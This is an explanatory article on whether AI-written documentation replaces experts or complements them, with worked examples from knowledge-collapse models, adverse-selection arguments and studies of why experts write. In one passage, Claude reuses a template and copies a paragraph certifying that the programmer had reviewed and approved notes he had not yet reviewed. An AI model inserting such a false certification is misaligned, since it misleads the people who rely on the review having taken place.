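# AI-Generated Documentation and Explanations: Do They Replace Experts, and What Happens to Experts' Reasons to Share Knowledge?

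## What documentation does and why experts write it

Documentation is text that explains how something works, how to use it, or why somebody made it the way they did. Examples include a car's service manual, a hospital's instructions for an infusion pump, and the notes programmers leave beside their code. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of it, and they usually already understood what they were describing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now write it too, in seconds and at almost no cost.

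*Generated documentation* means reference pages, guides, code comments or records of how something works that a language model writes. A *generated explanation* is an answer that a model writes for one person on request. Whether either can replace an expert depends on what experts can do that other people can't. *Expertise* is the ability to solve new problems in a field and to judge whether a solution is sound, and a person could memorise a whole manual without having it.

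Most of the research comes from software, because programmers do a lot of their writing on public websites, where researchers can count and read it. Nurses and machinists also write things down, but far less of that writing is open to study, and findings about programmers may not apply to them.

### Reference, instructions, rationale, explanation

*Diátaxis* (Procida, 2026), a guide for writers of technical documentation, sorts documents by what the reader needs and illustrates the types with cooking. A tutorial is like teaching a child to cook, where it hardly matters how the dish turns out. A how-to guide is like a recipe for someone who can already cook. Reference is like the label on a packet, and explanation gives background and reasons. Regrouping these types by where the knowledge comes from helps show what a machine can write.

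Reference text describes what a thing does, such as which inputs a piece of software accepts. For software, the code gives a machine nearly all the material it needs, because the code determines what the program does. Programmers automated part of this work long before language models, with tools such as Javadoc that collect the comments in a program and lay them out as pages. Procida likes the way such pages stay faithful to the code, but complains that too many developers think they need no other documentation. A language model can also write the comments, but it has only the code to work from, and the code may not do what its makers intended. The model may therefore describe a fault in the code as a feature.

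Writing tutorials and how-to guides also requires knowledge of the reader. A model can take the steps from the code or older guides, but the code mostly doesn't show what people are trying to do or where they go wrong. Procida's example of a useless instruction is to turn the tap clockwise to shut off the water; the reader may instead need to know how much water to run for a given purpose. *Software Engineering at Google* advises engineers to write a tutorial when they first join a team, noting every step as they go, presumably because newcomers still run into problems that their colleagues stopped noticing years ago.

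Rationale is the record of why people built something as they did, including what they tried or considered and gave up. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, looked for it in 63 changes to five widely used open-source Java projects. They read everything linked to each change, searching for nine kinds of reason, and found seven, scattered across different sources. The short message that a programmer attaches to a change mostly gave its goal. The need for the change and the alternatives to it appeared more often in bug reports and in the discussions where developers review proposed changes. In one case, a programmer removed support for a networking feature and wrote only "Dropping ALPN support". The reason, a flaw in Android 4.4 that could crash the program, was in a code comment and two bug reports, one of which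 also listed workarounds that developers had considered.

Sun and colleagues then built a tool on a language model to gather these fragments. It found 93% of the sentences that gave a goal, a need or an alternative, but only about half of the sentences it picked out did so. Raters judged its summaries accurate. So a model can do the tedious work of assembling reasons that people wrote down in pieces. The sample favors the tool somewhat, because it comes from big public projects whose developers argue in writing, and the researchers had excluded sprawling changes whose reasons would be hard to trace. The tool can't recover reasons that colleagues discussed only in person or on a call.

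A model can partly reconstruct a program's design from its code. Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *The Code of Theseus*, had models recover requirements and architecture documents from source code. Another model, acting as judge, rated the documents clear and consistent but less reliably correct, and not always at the right level of abstraction. The researchers also had a coding agent rebuild 29 software libraries, with and without the recovered documents, and concluded that the documents carry design information that the software's tests do not. However, options that developers discussed but never coded leave no trace in the program, so a model can't recover them from the code.

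An explanation to one person differs from all of these because it starts from that person's own case. A colleague can give one, and so can a chatbot once the asker has pasted in the error message. The chatbot combines what it absorbed in training with what the asker supplies, and it goes wrong when the answer depends on a local fact that nobody has written down. *Why do developers love clean code but hate writing documentation?* (2024), published by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, has an example from the site's co-founder Joel Spolsky. A new building superintendent understands plumbing, but does not know that in this building you have to kick the boiler twice on Thursday to prevent a leak over the weekend.

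### Tacit knowledge

The boiler trick would fit on a sticky note, but some knowledge is much harder to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives three examples. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, or with a wrong idea of how. Claus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Medical students can't use a textbook's list of symptoms until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

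Polanyi thought such knowledge could be put partly into words. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, which can help in training. But the learner still has to find the knack of combining them, and Polanyi thought a pupil who does so has discovered something the teacher could not tell them.

In discussions of AI and documentation, "tacit knowledge" usually covers both what skilled people haven't put into words and what they can't fully put into words. Writing down the first kind may take an expert only an hour, so it matters a great deal whether the expert has a reason to do it. But no reward would enable someone to describe fully how to ride a bicycle. A model might still learn some of what experts can't state from thousands of worked cases, somewhat as a medical student does, though it would be learning from the experts' work rather than their manuals.

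### What the writer gets back

The *return to writing* is everything an expert gains from writing something down. In *Why People Contribute Software Documentation*, Arya, Guo and Robillard (2024) interviewed 26 volunteers who regularly publish articles or videos about software and asked how they had come to do it.

Reputation and jobs came up most often. Thirteen of the 26 described their public writing as a portfolio to show employers or customers, and a few of them had employers who encouraged it. Nine mentioned money, though they often earned less than they had hoped. One had wanted to earn a living from YouTube but makes only a small amount. Customers can be worth more than advertising income. In Write That Blog's *The impact of technical blogging*, a collection of interviews, Glauber Costa describes blog posts as a large and steady source of people interested in a product.

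Some volunteers also wrote to learn, or to avoid forgetting what they had learned. One, a former English teacher, had found that teaching what a verb is required understanding it properly first, and expected the same of programming. Another had spent three hours fixing a problem, then three more rediscovering the solution when the problem came up again a month later. Others wanted to give something back after learning from free videos, or were frustrated by obscure official manuals and wrote what they wished they had found. Some enjoy writing, and one blogger expects to continue for as long as it stays enjoyable.

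Documentation also stops people asking the same question, a benefit that matters most inside an organisation. Google's handbook describes this as probably the biggest benefit to the writer over time. Writing also tests the work, since an engineer who cannot explain a design has probably not designed it well. Fame and job offers matter less inside a company. In *Blogging developer knowledge*, Parnin, Treude and Storey (2013) report that many developers said the benefits of public blogging did not directly carry over to corporate settings.

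These interviews are good evidence of what keeps writers writing, but they can't be used to estimate how many experts the same rewards fail to motivate, because Arya and colleagues recruited only people who were already publishing. They did part of the recruiting in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and most of the volunteers had been writing for years, so their motives mostly date from before chatbots.

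### Why experts wrote too little

Google attributes poor documentation partly to the fact that the author does the work up front and sees little benefit at first, while hundreds or thousands of people may read the result. Somebody also has to keep the page up to date. Stack Overflow cites research that found developers spend about 11% of their working hours on documentation, and adds that it is among the first things to slip under deadline pressure.

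Suppose an engineer spends three hours tracking down a rare bug in a library that thousands of people use, and writing up the fix would take another hour. If there is a one-in-five chance that she will meet the bug again after forgetting the solution, the write-up would save her 36 minutes on average. If forty strangers will hit the same bug and the write-up would save each of them two hours, it would save them eighty hours in total. She will still move on to her next task without writing it unless reputation, enjoyment and other benefits are worth another 24 minutes to her.

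In that sense, experts undersupplied useful public write-ups before AI. Much writing, though, is of little benefit to anyone. When Google retired an old internal wiki, it found that about 90% of the documents had had no views or updates in the previous few months.

Economists call two things *substitutes* when more of one lowers the value of an extra unit of the other, and *complements* when more of one raises it. A chatbot can be either for the engineer. If it can find the fix in ten minutes, her note saves her ten minutes instead of three hours when she meets the bug again, which averages out to two minutes because she may never meet it again. Strangers ask the chatbot too, so fewer of them see her name. The chatbot is then a substitute for her write-up. If instead it turns her rough notes into a finished post in ten minutes, she can produce six posts in an hour instead of one, and the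 chatbot is a complement to her time. With both changes, she would spend ten minutes to save an expected two, a worse return on her time than before. But strangers would lose much less if she didn't write the post, since they too could get the fix in ten minutes. Whether a drop in public writing does harm therefore depends on whether the chatbot can find fixes without someone's write-up to learn from, which is doubtful for rare bugs.

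The engineer's three hours of digging matter as well as her hour of writing. While looking for the fault, she learns how the library works, and some of what she learns reaches other people through a bug report or a conversation with a colleague. This is a *learning externality*, a benefit that one person's effort to understand something brings to others, and for which that person gets no reward. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a physician who works through a difficult diagnosis, learning about one patient and also adding a little to medical knowledge.

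Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a formal model of this by-product. They separate *general knowledge*, which is useful to everyone in a field, from *context-specific knowledge*, which applies to one person's case. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language summary of their work, gives an example from investing, where how stocks differ from treasury bonds is general knowledge and how much risk a particular saver can stand is context-specific. People tend to learn both at once. In the model, general knowledge complements effort because it makes an hour spent on one's own case more productive, while machine advice about that case substitutes for the hour. The by-product can therefore disappear without anyone deciding to stop writing, because an engineer who gets the fix from a chatbot doesn't investigate the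 problem.

### The two positions

One position is that generated text mostly substitutes for experts' effort, so people investigate and publish less once a machine answers their questions. The shared stock of knowledge, which the machines also depend on, then shrinks. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, it can disappear if the machine's advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response.

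The opposing view is that generated text mostly complements experts, because it spares them a chore they tend to put off. Stack Overflow argues that this leaves them more time to build things and solve problems. On this view, more knowledge gets written down, and the judgement and unwritten reasons that a machine cannot get from existing text become more valuable.

Five questions divide them:

- Is generated documentation good enough to stand in for an expert's, particularly where nobody wrote the reasons down?
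- Do experts share less in public now that machines answer questions, and is what goes missing something the machines needed?
- Have reputation, income and the other returns to writing shrunk, or have they moved to different kinds of writing?
- How much do experts learn by explaining, and so lose when a model explains for them?
- Do readers of generated explanations gain a skill they can still use without the tool, or mainly the feeling of having understood?

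## The case that generated explanations drain shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues have made the most detailed case that machine answers can drain a shared stock of knowledge. In their model, the AI gives sound advice that leaves everyone who takes it better off at the time, but the stock still shrinks because people do less of the investigating that used to maintain it.

### How the model works

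Each person in the model has to estimate one general quantity, such as how a disease works, and one context-specific quantity, such as how badly it has affected a particular patient. The person succeeds if both estimates fall within one unit of the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a good context-specific estimate is useless without a good general one, since a doctor who reads the symptoms perfectly but misunderstands the disease may still be unable to treat it.

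They measure knowledge by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. An estimate with a precision of 1 lands within one unit of the truth 68% of the time. At a precision of 4 it does so 95% of the time, and at 9 it almost always does. This chance, G, rises steeply with precision at first and then flattens. Much of what follows depends on the flattening. Once someone is right about their case 95% of the time, more information about it can't help much.

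Let X be the precision of the group's general knowledge, which is the shared stock, and let Y be the precision of what one person knows about their own case. Y is a sum:

Y = 1/σ² + λI·e + τA

The term 1/σ² is how much the person could guess about the case beforehand, e is their effort, λI is how much each unit of effort reveals about the case, and τA is the precision of the AI's advice. The AI appears nowhere else in the basic model, so it helps with the case but adds nothing to X.

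People put in effort up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

ΔX·G(X)·λI·g(Y) = e^(α−1)

ΔX is the extra value of getting both estimates right together, and g(Y) is the slope of G at Y, or how much slightly more precision about the case improves the odds. The right-hand side is the cost of one more unit of effort, and α, which is always above 1, sets how fast that cost rises. If the group knows a lot, G(X) is high and people work harder. Better AI advice raises Y, which lowers g(Y), so they work less.

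The stock then changes from one period to the next:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG·E(t)) + Σ²

E is the whole group's effort, and λG is how much each unit of it adds, as a by-product, to the group's shared general knowledge. Σ² is how much general knowledge goes out of date each period, as new diseases appear or software changes, so the group has to keep learning just to hold X steady. But the effort condition includes no reward for adding to the shared knowledge, because one person's contribution is too small to affect that person.

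### A worked example

For a group of ten, with ΔX, λI, λG and σ² equal to 1, α equal to 2 and Σ² equal to 0.081, the effort condition simplifies to e = G(X)·g(Y).

Without AI, a stock of 4 sustains itself. G(X) is 0.95 and g(Y) is 0.20, so each person puts in about 0.19 of effort. That brings Y to 1.19, and the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.73, or about 0.69. Together the ten people add 1.92 to the stock, bringing it to 5.92. Ageing then returns the stock to 4, since 1/5.92 + 0.081 ≈ 1/4.

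If everyone now gets an AI with a precision of 4, whose advice alone would be within one unit of the truth 95% of the time, Y jumps to about 5. More information about the case is worth a fourteenth of what it was, and effort falls from 0.19 to 0.014. The chance of success rises to 0.93 at once, because the group still has its old stock to draw on. But the ten now add only 0.14 to that stock, and by the next period X is 3.1. It keeps falling, ever more slowly, and settles at about 1.1. By then effort is 0.010 and the chance of success is 0.68, slightly lower than before the AI.

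In the example, success stays above its old level for about twenty periods before falling below it, so a researcher who compared groups with and without AI soon after its arrival would correctly report a large gain. Short-run productivity studies therefore can't refute the model, but evidence on whether people keep learning and contributing could. Using the AI is still reasonable for each person, because someone who gave it up in period thirty would do worse at their own task and restore almost none of the stock of shared knowledge.

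The long-run outcome depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. The table uses the same group and the same formulas.

| Precision of the AI | How often its advice alone is within one unit | Effort per person | Stock X | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.19 | 4.0 | 0.69 |
| 1.6 | 79% | 0.057 | 2.4 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.010 | 1.1 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 99.5% | 0.0006 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

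When the AI's precision is 4, people are very slightly better off with it in the long run if the effort they save also counts. Success minus the cost of effort is 0.68 with the AI and 0.67 without it. When its precision is 8, they are far worse off with it, even though its advice is nearly perfect.

### Why the best accuracy is below the maximum

In this example, people do best in the long run when the AI's precision is around 1.6. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result for their model in general, given a mild condition on how much people can guess about their cases beforehand. Long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some level, which can be zero, and then falls to nothing as accuracy becomes perfect.

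As AI advice gets better, each further improvement brings less benefit and does more damage. The benefit shrinks because an adviser who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve. The damage grows because the less general knowledge remains, the more harm each further loss does. A person choosing between a good AI and a better one sees only the benefit, since the loss falls on people who later rely on the same stock of knowledge.

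In the model, nearly perfect advice can leave people helpless because the AI advises only on the particular case, and a person still has to supply the general understanding needed to use that advice. One of the main points critics dispute is how far this assumption fits an AI that can carry out the whole task itself.

### Erosion and collapse

The example shows erosion rather than collapse, because with α set to 2, any group that starts with some general knowledge settles at a level above zero. Acemoglu and colleagues define *knowledge collapse* as a long-run state in which X has gone to zero and nobody makes the effort that would rebuild it. A community can slide into that state and stay there only if α is below 1.25.

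The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, and here it equals 1/(α−1). When α is 2, the elasticity is 1, so a 10% smaller reward reduces effort by about 10%. When α is 1.25, the elasticity is 4, and the same drop in reward cuts effort by about a third.

The 1.25 threshold for α comes from how the stock, X, behaves when it is already tiny. Under the law of motion, holding a tiny stock steady takes effort proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))). If α is below 1.25, that exponent is greater than 2, so as X shrinks, effort falls faster than the amount needed to maintain the stock, and the stock drains away. If α is above 1.25, people put in more than enough effort and the stock recovers.

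When α is below 1.25, the outcome also depends on the community's past. As long as the AI isn't too accurate, the stock can settle at either a high level or zero, with a tipping point in between. The stock recovers from small losses if it stays above the tipping point, but declines to zero if it falls below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, the high level no longer exists, so a small improvement in the AI could start a decline to zero in a community that had looked stable.

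Nobody knows which side of 1.25 real professions are on. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that the model depends critically on the elasticity, but the paper presenting it doesn't estimate that number. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the elasticity to be lower where institutions set a minimum, as medicine does with its years of compulsory training. Volunteers who answer software questions have no such minimum and can stop. I'd be wary of putting too much weight on the threshold, though, because in the last row of the table α is 2, safely outside the collapse range, and the group still loses more than nine-tenths of its stock.

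Other theorists have reached similar results in different ways. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population that can copy from an AI, which tracks the population's average. They found a version of Rogers' paradox, an older result in which copying saves each copier the effort of learning but leaves the population no better off. The paradox disappeared when people who had copied a bad answer could then learn for themselves. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes the same kind of tipping point in one person's abilities. All of these theories assume some trade-off between relying on AI and learning, so their agreement is weak evidence about how people behave.

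### If AI adds to general knowledge

The basic model assumes that AI contributes nothing general. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this in an extension on *synthetic data*, meaning knowledge that AI generates without any human learning, for example by playing a game against itself or by searching for proofs that a computer can check. They add a constant amount, τsyn, to the stock in each period:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG·E(t) + τsyn) + Σ²

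The stock of knowledge can then no longer settle at zero, so the worst outcome is a low stock. More accurate advice still lowers it, because people still cut their effort.

A small contribution from AI makes a large difference in the worked example. If the AI's precision stays at 4 and τsyn is 0.25, about an eighth of what the ten people used to add each period, the stock settles near 2 and the chance of success at about 0.82, compared with 0.69 without AI. The pessimistic result for an AI of that accuracy therefore requires the AI's own general contribution to be close to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues defend that assumption for fields where checking a claim is slow or expensive, because a model that learns from its own unchecked output tends to recycle its existing claims. They accept that the assumption fits badly where a machine can verify the result. Software lies between the two, because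 a machine can test whether a fix stops a crash but may not be able to tell whether the program now does what its users wanted.

AI could also help by spreading what people learn more widely, which would act like an increase in the group's size. In another extension, the group's effective size grows exponentially with the AI's accuracy. The stock still vanishes as accuracy increases unless that growth is fast enough. When α is 2, each extra unit of AI precision has to multiply the effective size by at least about 1.65.

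The model also leaves out the decision to write, which matters a good deal for documentation. In it, general knowledge spreads automatically, in a fixed relation to the effort people put into their own cases. One extension loosens that relation, so that a cut in effort reduces the public contribution by less, and this makes collapse harder to reach. But even there, nobody faces the choice of an engineer who has found her bug and must decide whether to spend another hour writing it up. If AI cuts that hour to ten minutes, more of what she learned may reach other people, which in the model's terms would raise λG or the size of the group. Whether this makes up for the investigation people no longer do is an empirical question.

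### Limiting accuracy and pooling knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues consider two kinds of remedy. One is to hold AI advice below its full accuracy, which a regulator in the model does by adding random error. If a community's stock of shared knowledge has fallen below the tipping point, the regulator first bans the advice, so that people have to learn for themselves and the stock recovers. It then allows the advice back, permanently capped at the accuracy that gives the highest long-run welfare. A community whose stock is still high needs only the cap. A ban comes too late if the stock has fallen below a second, lower tipping point, which exists even without AI.

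Such a cap would be hard to set because the best accuracy depends on α and on several other numbers that nobody has measured. The margin for error may also be small. In very large groups, the ratio of the best accuracy to the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain approaches 1/α, which is 83% if α is 1.2. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy and overshot by a little more than a fifth would then cause the collapse the cap was meant to prevent. A cap would also give every user worse advice today for the sake of people in the future, and Kallel and El Louadi consider it politically infeasible.

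The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, through public forums, open repositories and professional networks. In the model this always helps. It makes each person's effort more useful to others, and because a larger stock of shared knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, it also gives people a reason to learn more. But the benefits diminish. In large groups, the accuracy of AI that a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size, so to tolerate an AI that is twice as precise, a group of a thousand would have to grow to about a million.

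*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a chatbot trained on everybody's writing is the ideal way to pool knowledge. In the paper's model, people repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of the people they listen to, and an AI trains on the resulting beliefs and feeds its summary back to everyone. If the AI retrains quickly, it mostly takes in opinions that it has already shaped, and essentially no weighting of its training data reliably improves learning across different kinds of community. If it retrains slowly enough, such weightings exist. Aggregators that each cover one topic or community improve learning in all the settings the paper studies, even with fast retraining, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. If this is right, a forum for a single programming language,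 or a manual that its own users maintain, is a safer place to pool knowledge than a general chatbot.

### Answers from the middle of the range

Knowledge can also narrow without anyone putting in less effort. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, observes that language models tend to produce what is common in their training data and omit what is rare. If people get most of their information through such models, rare ideas drop out of circulation, and people come to think those ideas weren't worth much. Peterson calls this progressive narrowing "knowledge collapse." The phrase has two meanings in this literature, and Peterson's doesn't require the stock of knowledge to reach zero.

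Peterson simulated the process with 25 people, using a bell-shaped distribution with long tails as a metaphor for knowledge. In each round, a person can pay for a sample from the whole distribution, buy a cheaper AI sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. The hundred most recent samples make up the public picture of the truth. People earn more the closer they move that picture to the real distribution, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. They can learn this from earlier rounds.

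Peterson measured the gap between the public picture and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. Even people looking for neglected knowledge didn't find enough of it to keep the picture accurate.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The AI samples left out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over two-fifths of the distribution. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The narrowing also kept getting worse only if each new generation assumed that the knowledge it inherited was all there was. Otherwise the tails thinned for a while and then stabilized. The faster people learned the value of rare knowledge, the larger the price difference they could offset. The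 simulation therefore shows what would happen if models left out a lot, but finding out how much they actually leave out requires measuring them.

In documentation, the middle of the distribution includes topics such as how to install a popular library, which many pages already explain. The tail includes the Android flaw that led one programmer to drop a networking feature. A reader who gets a fluent answer about a problem's usual causes has little reason to look for the bug reports that explain the flaw.

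People can spread the narrowing too, even when they write every word themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of films while preparing an article on the best movie of all time. The article's substance comes from the model, but software that detects AI text would not flag it. Writers who all relied on Google's top results had a similar effect on each other, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

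### When checking stops paying

Shared knowledge also depends on somebody rewarding the people who have it. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, looks at the people who hand out those rewards, such as journal editors, hiring committees and the companies that run content platforms. They would like to favour work that rests on years of learning, but first they have to find out which work does. According to Cao, they will check only if

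reliability of the check × quality gap ≥ cost of the check

where reliability runs from 0, for a check that reveals nothing, to 1, for one that always identifies the source.

Suppose a piece of deep work is worth $100 to an editor, a shallow generated one is worth $40, and checking either costs $20. If the check has a reliability of 0.5, it is worth 0.5 × $60, or $30, so the editor checks. Models then get better at imitating the references, structure and tone of expert writing, and the check's reliability falls to 0.25. The check is now worth $15, less than it costs, so a sensible editor stops checking.

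From then on, every piece earns the average value of the pool. If deep work costs $70 to produce and makes up 60% of what comes in, the average is $76 and its writers cover their costs. As more cheap text arrives and deep work's share drops to 40%, the average falls to $64, below those costs. Some of the writers leave, which lowers the average again. Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example is the used-car market, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay the full price of a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling. Better models can speed this up by making the two kinds of work harder to tell apart. Cao accepts that replacing the expensive kind may be efficient if generated work is as good and nothing later depends on the difference.

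Cao's examples show that checking holds up where mistakes have serious consequences. Doctors still review AI-drafted discharge summaries, and lawyers check their citations because courts have punished lawyers who filed invented ones. Elsewhere, reviewers are struggling. An examination of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, found invented citations in at least 50 of them, which the three to five expert reviewers for each paper had missed. At cURL, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, about a fifth of the security reports received in 2025 were AI-generated. Only about 5% of all reports were valid, and the maintainer considered ending cash rewards for reports.

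These cases are good evidence for the first half of the argument, that people stop checking or can't keep up. They provide much less evidence about whether experts then leave. In the closest evidence Cao cites, young workers in occupations exposed to AI lost ground in employment while experienced workers held steady. That looks more like fewer people becoming experts than like existing experts giving up. It would still be a serious loss, because future work will need people who have learned how to check it.

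Some people expect deep work to survive as a luxury, as handwoven cloth did after the power loom. Cao replies that machine-made cloth doesn't affect the design of later looms, whereas today's writing shapes future research and becomes training data for future models. Cao would rather make checking worthwhile again by making it easier and by showing how a piece of work was produced. Voluntary labels won't do much by themselves, because producers who benefit from going unnoticed have no reason to use them.

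How much this applies to documentation depends on the kind. A maintainer can check an installation guide in a few minutes by following it on a clean machine. Checking an account of why a team rejected another design may require finding someone who was there.

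## The case that cheap documentation raises the value of expertise

People who hold the opposing view mostly accept that chatbots save their users some investigating, but they think the collapse argument leaves out other effects of AI. Experts know many things they have never written down, and AI has made writing them down much easier. AI systems also look up documentation themselves now, so a good page can help people who never open it. And experts who no longer have to answer the same routine question every week can spend the time on unsolved problems.

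### The cost of a page

*Programmers will document for Claude, but not for each other* (Dominus, 2026) describes a programmer who now has Claude write an overview of the problem and the changes at the end of a project. He saves it with the code, where a future colleague can search for it. Claude wrote the latest overview in ten seconds, instead of the hour he would have needed, and it was about as good as his own would have been. Reviewing it took him far less than an hour.

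He still reads every page closely because his name goes on it. In one case, Claude had used an earlier overview as a template and copied its last paragraph, which certified that he had read and approved the notes. That was true by the time he saw it, but a lazier reviewer would have certified a review that never took place.

An expert may not need to write at all. In an account on the website of the Pony programming language (Pony, 2026), a programmer describes pointing Claude at code from past projects and asking which engineering principles lay behind it. They discussed what each principle meant and where it stopped applying, and Claude then wrote the entire guidance file. Kallel and El Louadi expect similar gains outside software, for instance when an AI assistant helps a clinician turn a difficult case into a publishable report.

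Whether experts write more depends on how the fall in writing time compares with the fall in reward. Suppose an expert ends the year with notes on 30 problems, each of which she could publish as a page. The pages' value to her is spread evenly between 0 and 120 minutes of her time. She publishes a page if it is worth more to her than the time it takes to write.

| Situation | Worth of a page to her (minutes) | Time per page (minutes) | Problems she has notes on | Pages published |
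|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0–120 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Reward halves | 0–60 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Reward falls by nine-tenths | 0–12 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Reward halves, checking is slow | 0–60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Reward halves, she investigates less | 0–60 | 10 | 18 | 15 |

An expert publishes more whenever the time it takes to write falls by a larger proportion than the reward. Cutting an hour to ten minutes more than makes up for a halved reward, but not for losing nine-tenths of it.

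The ten minutes must also include checking. She can test installation steps quickly, but she may need 40 minutes to check a fluent account of an old design decision, and in that case she publishes less than she did before AI.

The last row matters most for the collapse argument. If she asks a chatbot instead of investigating and has notes on only 18 problems, faster writing just makes up the difference. In the collapse model's group of ten, introducing an AI with a precision of 4 immediately cut effort by more than nine-tenths. A cut that large would leave her with notes on about two problems, too few for 15 pages however fast she writes.

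### Documentation for AI readers

A manual page used to help only the people who opened it. Coding agents and support chatbots now look pages up while they work, so one page can improve many answers. *Nobody has been in charge for decades* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents made 257 million requests to documentation sites hosted by Mintlify, while people loaded 131 million pages. Wang runs Mintlify and admits that it stands to gain from the argument. The figures show that a large share of the traffic on these sites now comes from machines, but not that machines served twice as many people, because an agent may make several requests to answer one question.

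Mistakes spread just as widely. Wang gives the examples of an outdated setup guide and a pricing page that contradicts the help center. A person might suspect an error and ask a colleague, but an agent is likely to copy it into code or support answers thousands of times before anyone notices. Wang concludes that companies need someone to decide which of two conflicting sources is right, update the text when the product changes, and track what agents search for without finding. He calls this work knowledge engineering. Deciding between sources takes expertise, because the person has to know the product well enough to see which one is wrong.

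Balter (2026), in *Your documentation quality is your AI quality now*, similarly argues that teams with current, well-organised documents get noticeably better answers from AI tools, while teams whose knowledge is scattered get generic ones. Balter wrote the same short vacation policy twice in Microsoft Word, once with Word's heading and list styles and once with bold type and hand-typed numbers. The two looked alike on screen. After conversion to plain text, the first still had a heading and a numbered list, while the second had a bold sentence and two paragraphs that started with numbers. A cruder converter split a table of leave allowances into twelve separate lines, so the figure 15 was no longer connected to "days per year". Chatbots use better converters, but their users can't see what was lost. The test shows how structure can be lost before a document reaches a model, but it doesn't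 measure how much keeping that structure improves the answers. That claim rests on Balter's experience.

If good source text is useful in this way, people should be writing more of it, and some programmers apparently are. *Documentation is a message in a bottle* (2026), which Dominus published on The Universe of Discourse a few days before the post about overviews, repeats a complaint he kept seeing on the social network Mastodon that programmers who skip notes for their colleagues will write detailed ones for AI. The notes are files such as CLAUDE.md, which hold background and instructions for a coding agent. Nobody had counted them, so the complaint is an impression that several annoyed programmers shared.

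The post offers two explanations. One is that an author can count on Claude to read the file, while few colleagues will read it carefully. The other, which Dominus credits to Rik Signes and finds more likely, is that colleagues remember what someone tells them and Claude doesn't. Suppose a note takes half an hour to write. A colleague needs only one two-minute explanation, so the note isn't worth writing. An agent that starts every session from nothing needs that explanation each time. By the fifteenth session, the explanations have taken as long as writing the note, and by the fiftieth they have taken 100 minutes.

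Documentation has long had the problem that the author does the work and other people get the benefit. When an AI reads the file, much of the benefit returns to the author, and colleagues can read it too. Dominus also benefited unexpectedly from a plan he had written mostly for himself, which expanded a two-line task description to three pages. His company then gave the other half of the job to its head of product, who wasn't a professional programmer and was building it with Claude. She gave Claude his plan, and the resulting design matched his own ideas so closely that he asked whether she had done so.

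But authors get this benefit only if they or their employers use the AI. A volunteer who solves a stranger's problem on a public forum saves no time when a chatbot repeats the solution to thousands of people. Notes for agents also tend to cover a single project, and many sit in company repositories that outsiders can't read. The reach argument is therefore much stronger for documentation inside organisations than for general knowledge shared publicly.

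### When automation raises the value of expertise

Experts do more than explain, and a machine that takes over the explaining may make their other tasks more valuable. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on which tasks the machine takes over. They assume that each worker must do all the tasks left in a job, and that a more expert person can do everything a less expert one can. If software automates the easier tasks, the remaining job demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it automates the hardest ones, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment grows.

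Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their average pay rose 39% after inflation, while their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the record-keeping and price calculations, which had been the expert part of their job, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell 13% and their numbers nearly tripled.

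Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They scored the expertise of each task by the words in its official description, assuming that specialised work is described in rare words particular to one field. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Where the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by about 18%. Employment fell as required expertise rose, though they accept that limited demand for accounting might also explain the decline in accounting clerks.

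In their formal model, tasks run from 0 (the easiest that takes any expertise) to 1 (the hardest), and machines can do every task up to a level I. Take a support engineer whose hardest task is at 0.6. When I rises from 0.3 to 0.5, machines do more of her simple work and she produces more, so her expertise becomes more valuable and her pay tends to rise. When I passes 0.6, anyone can do what is left of her job, so her expertise loses its value and her pay drops to that of unskilled work.

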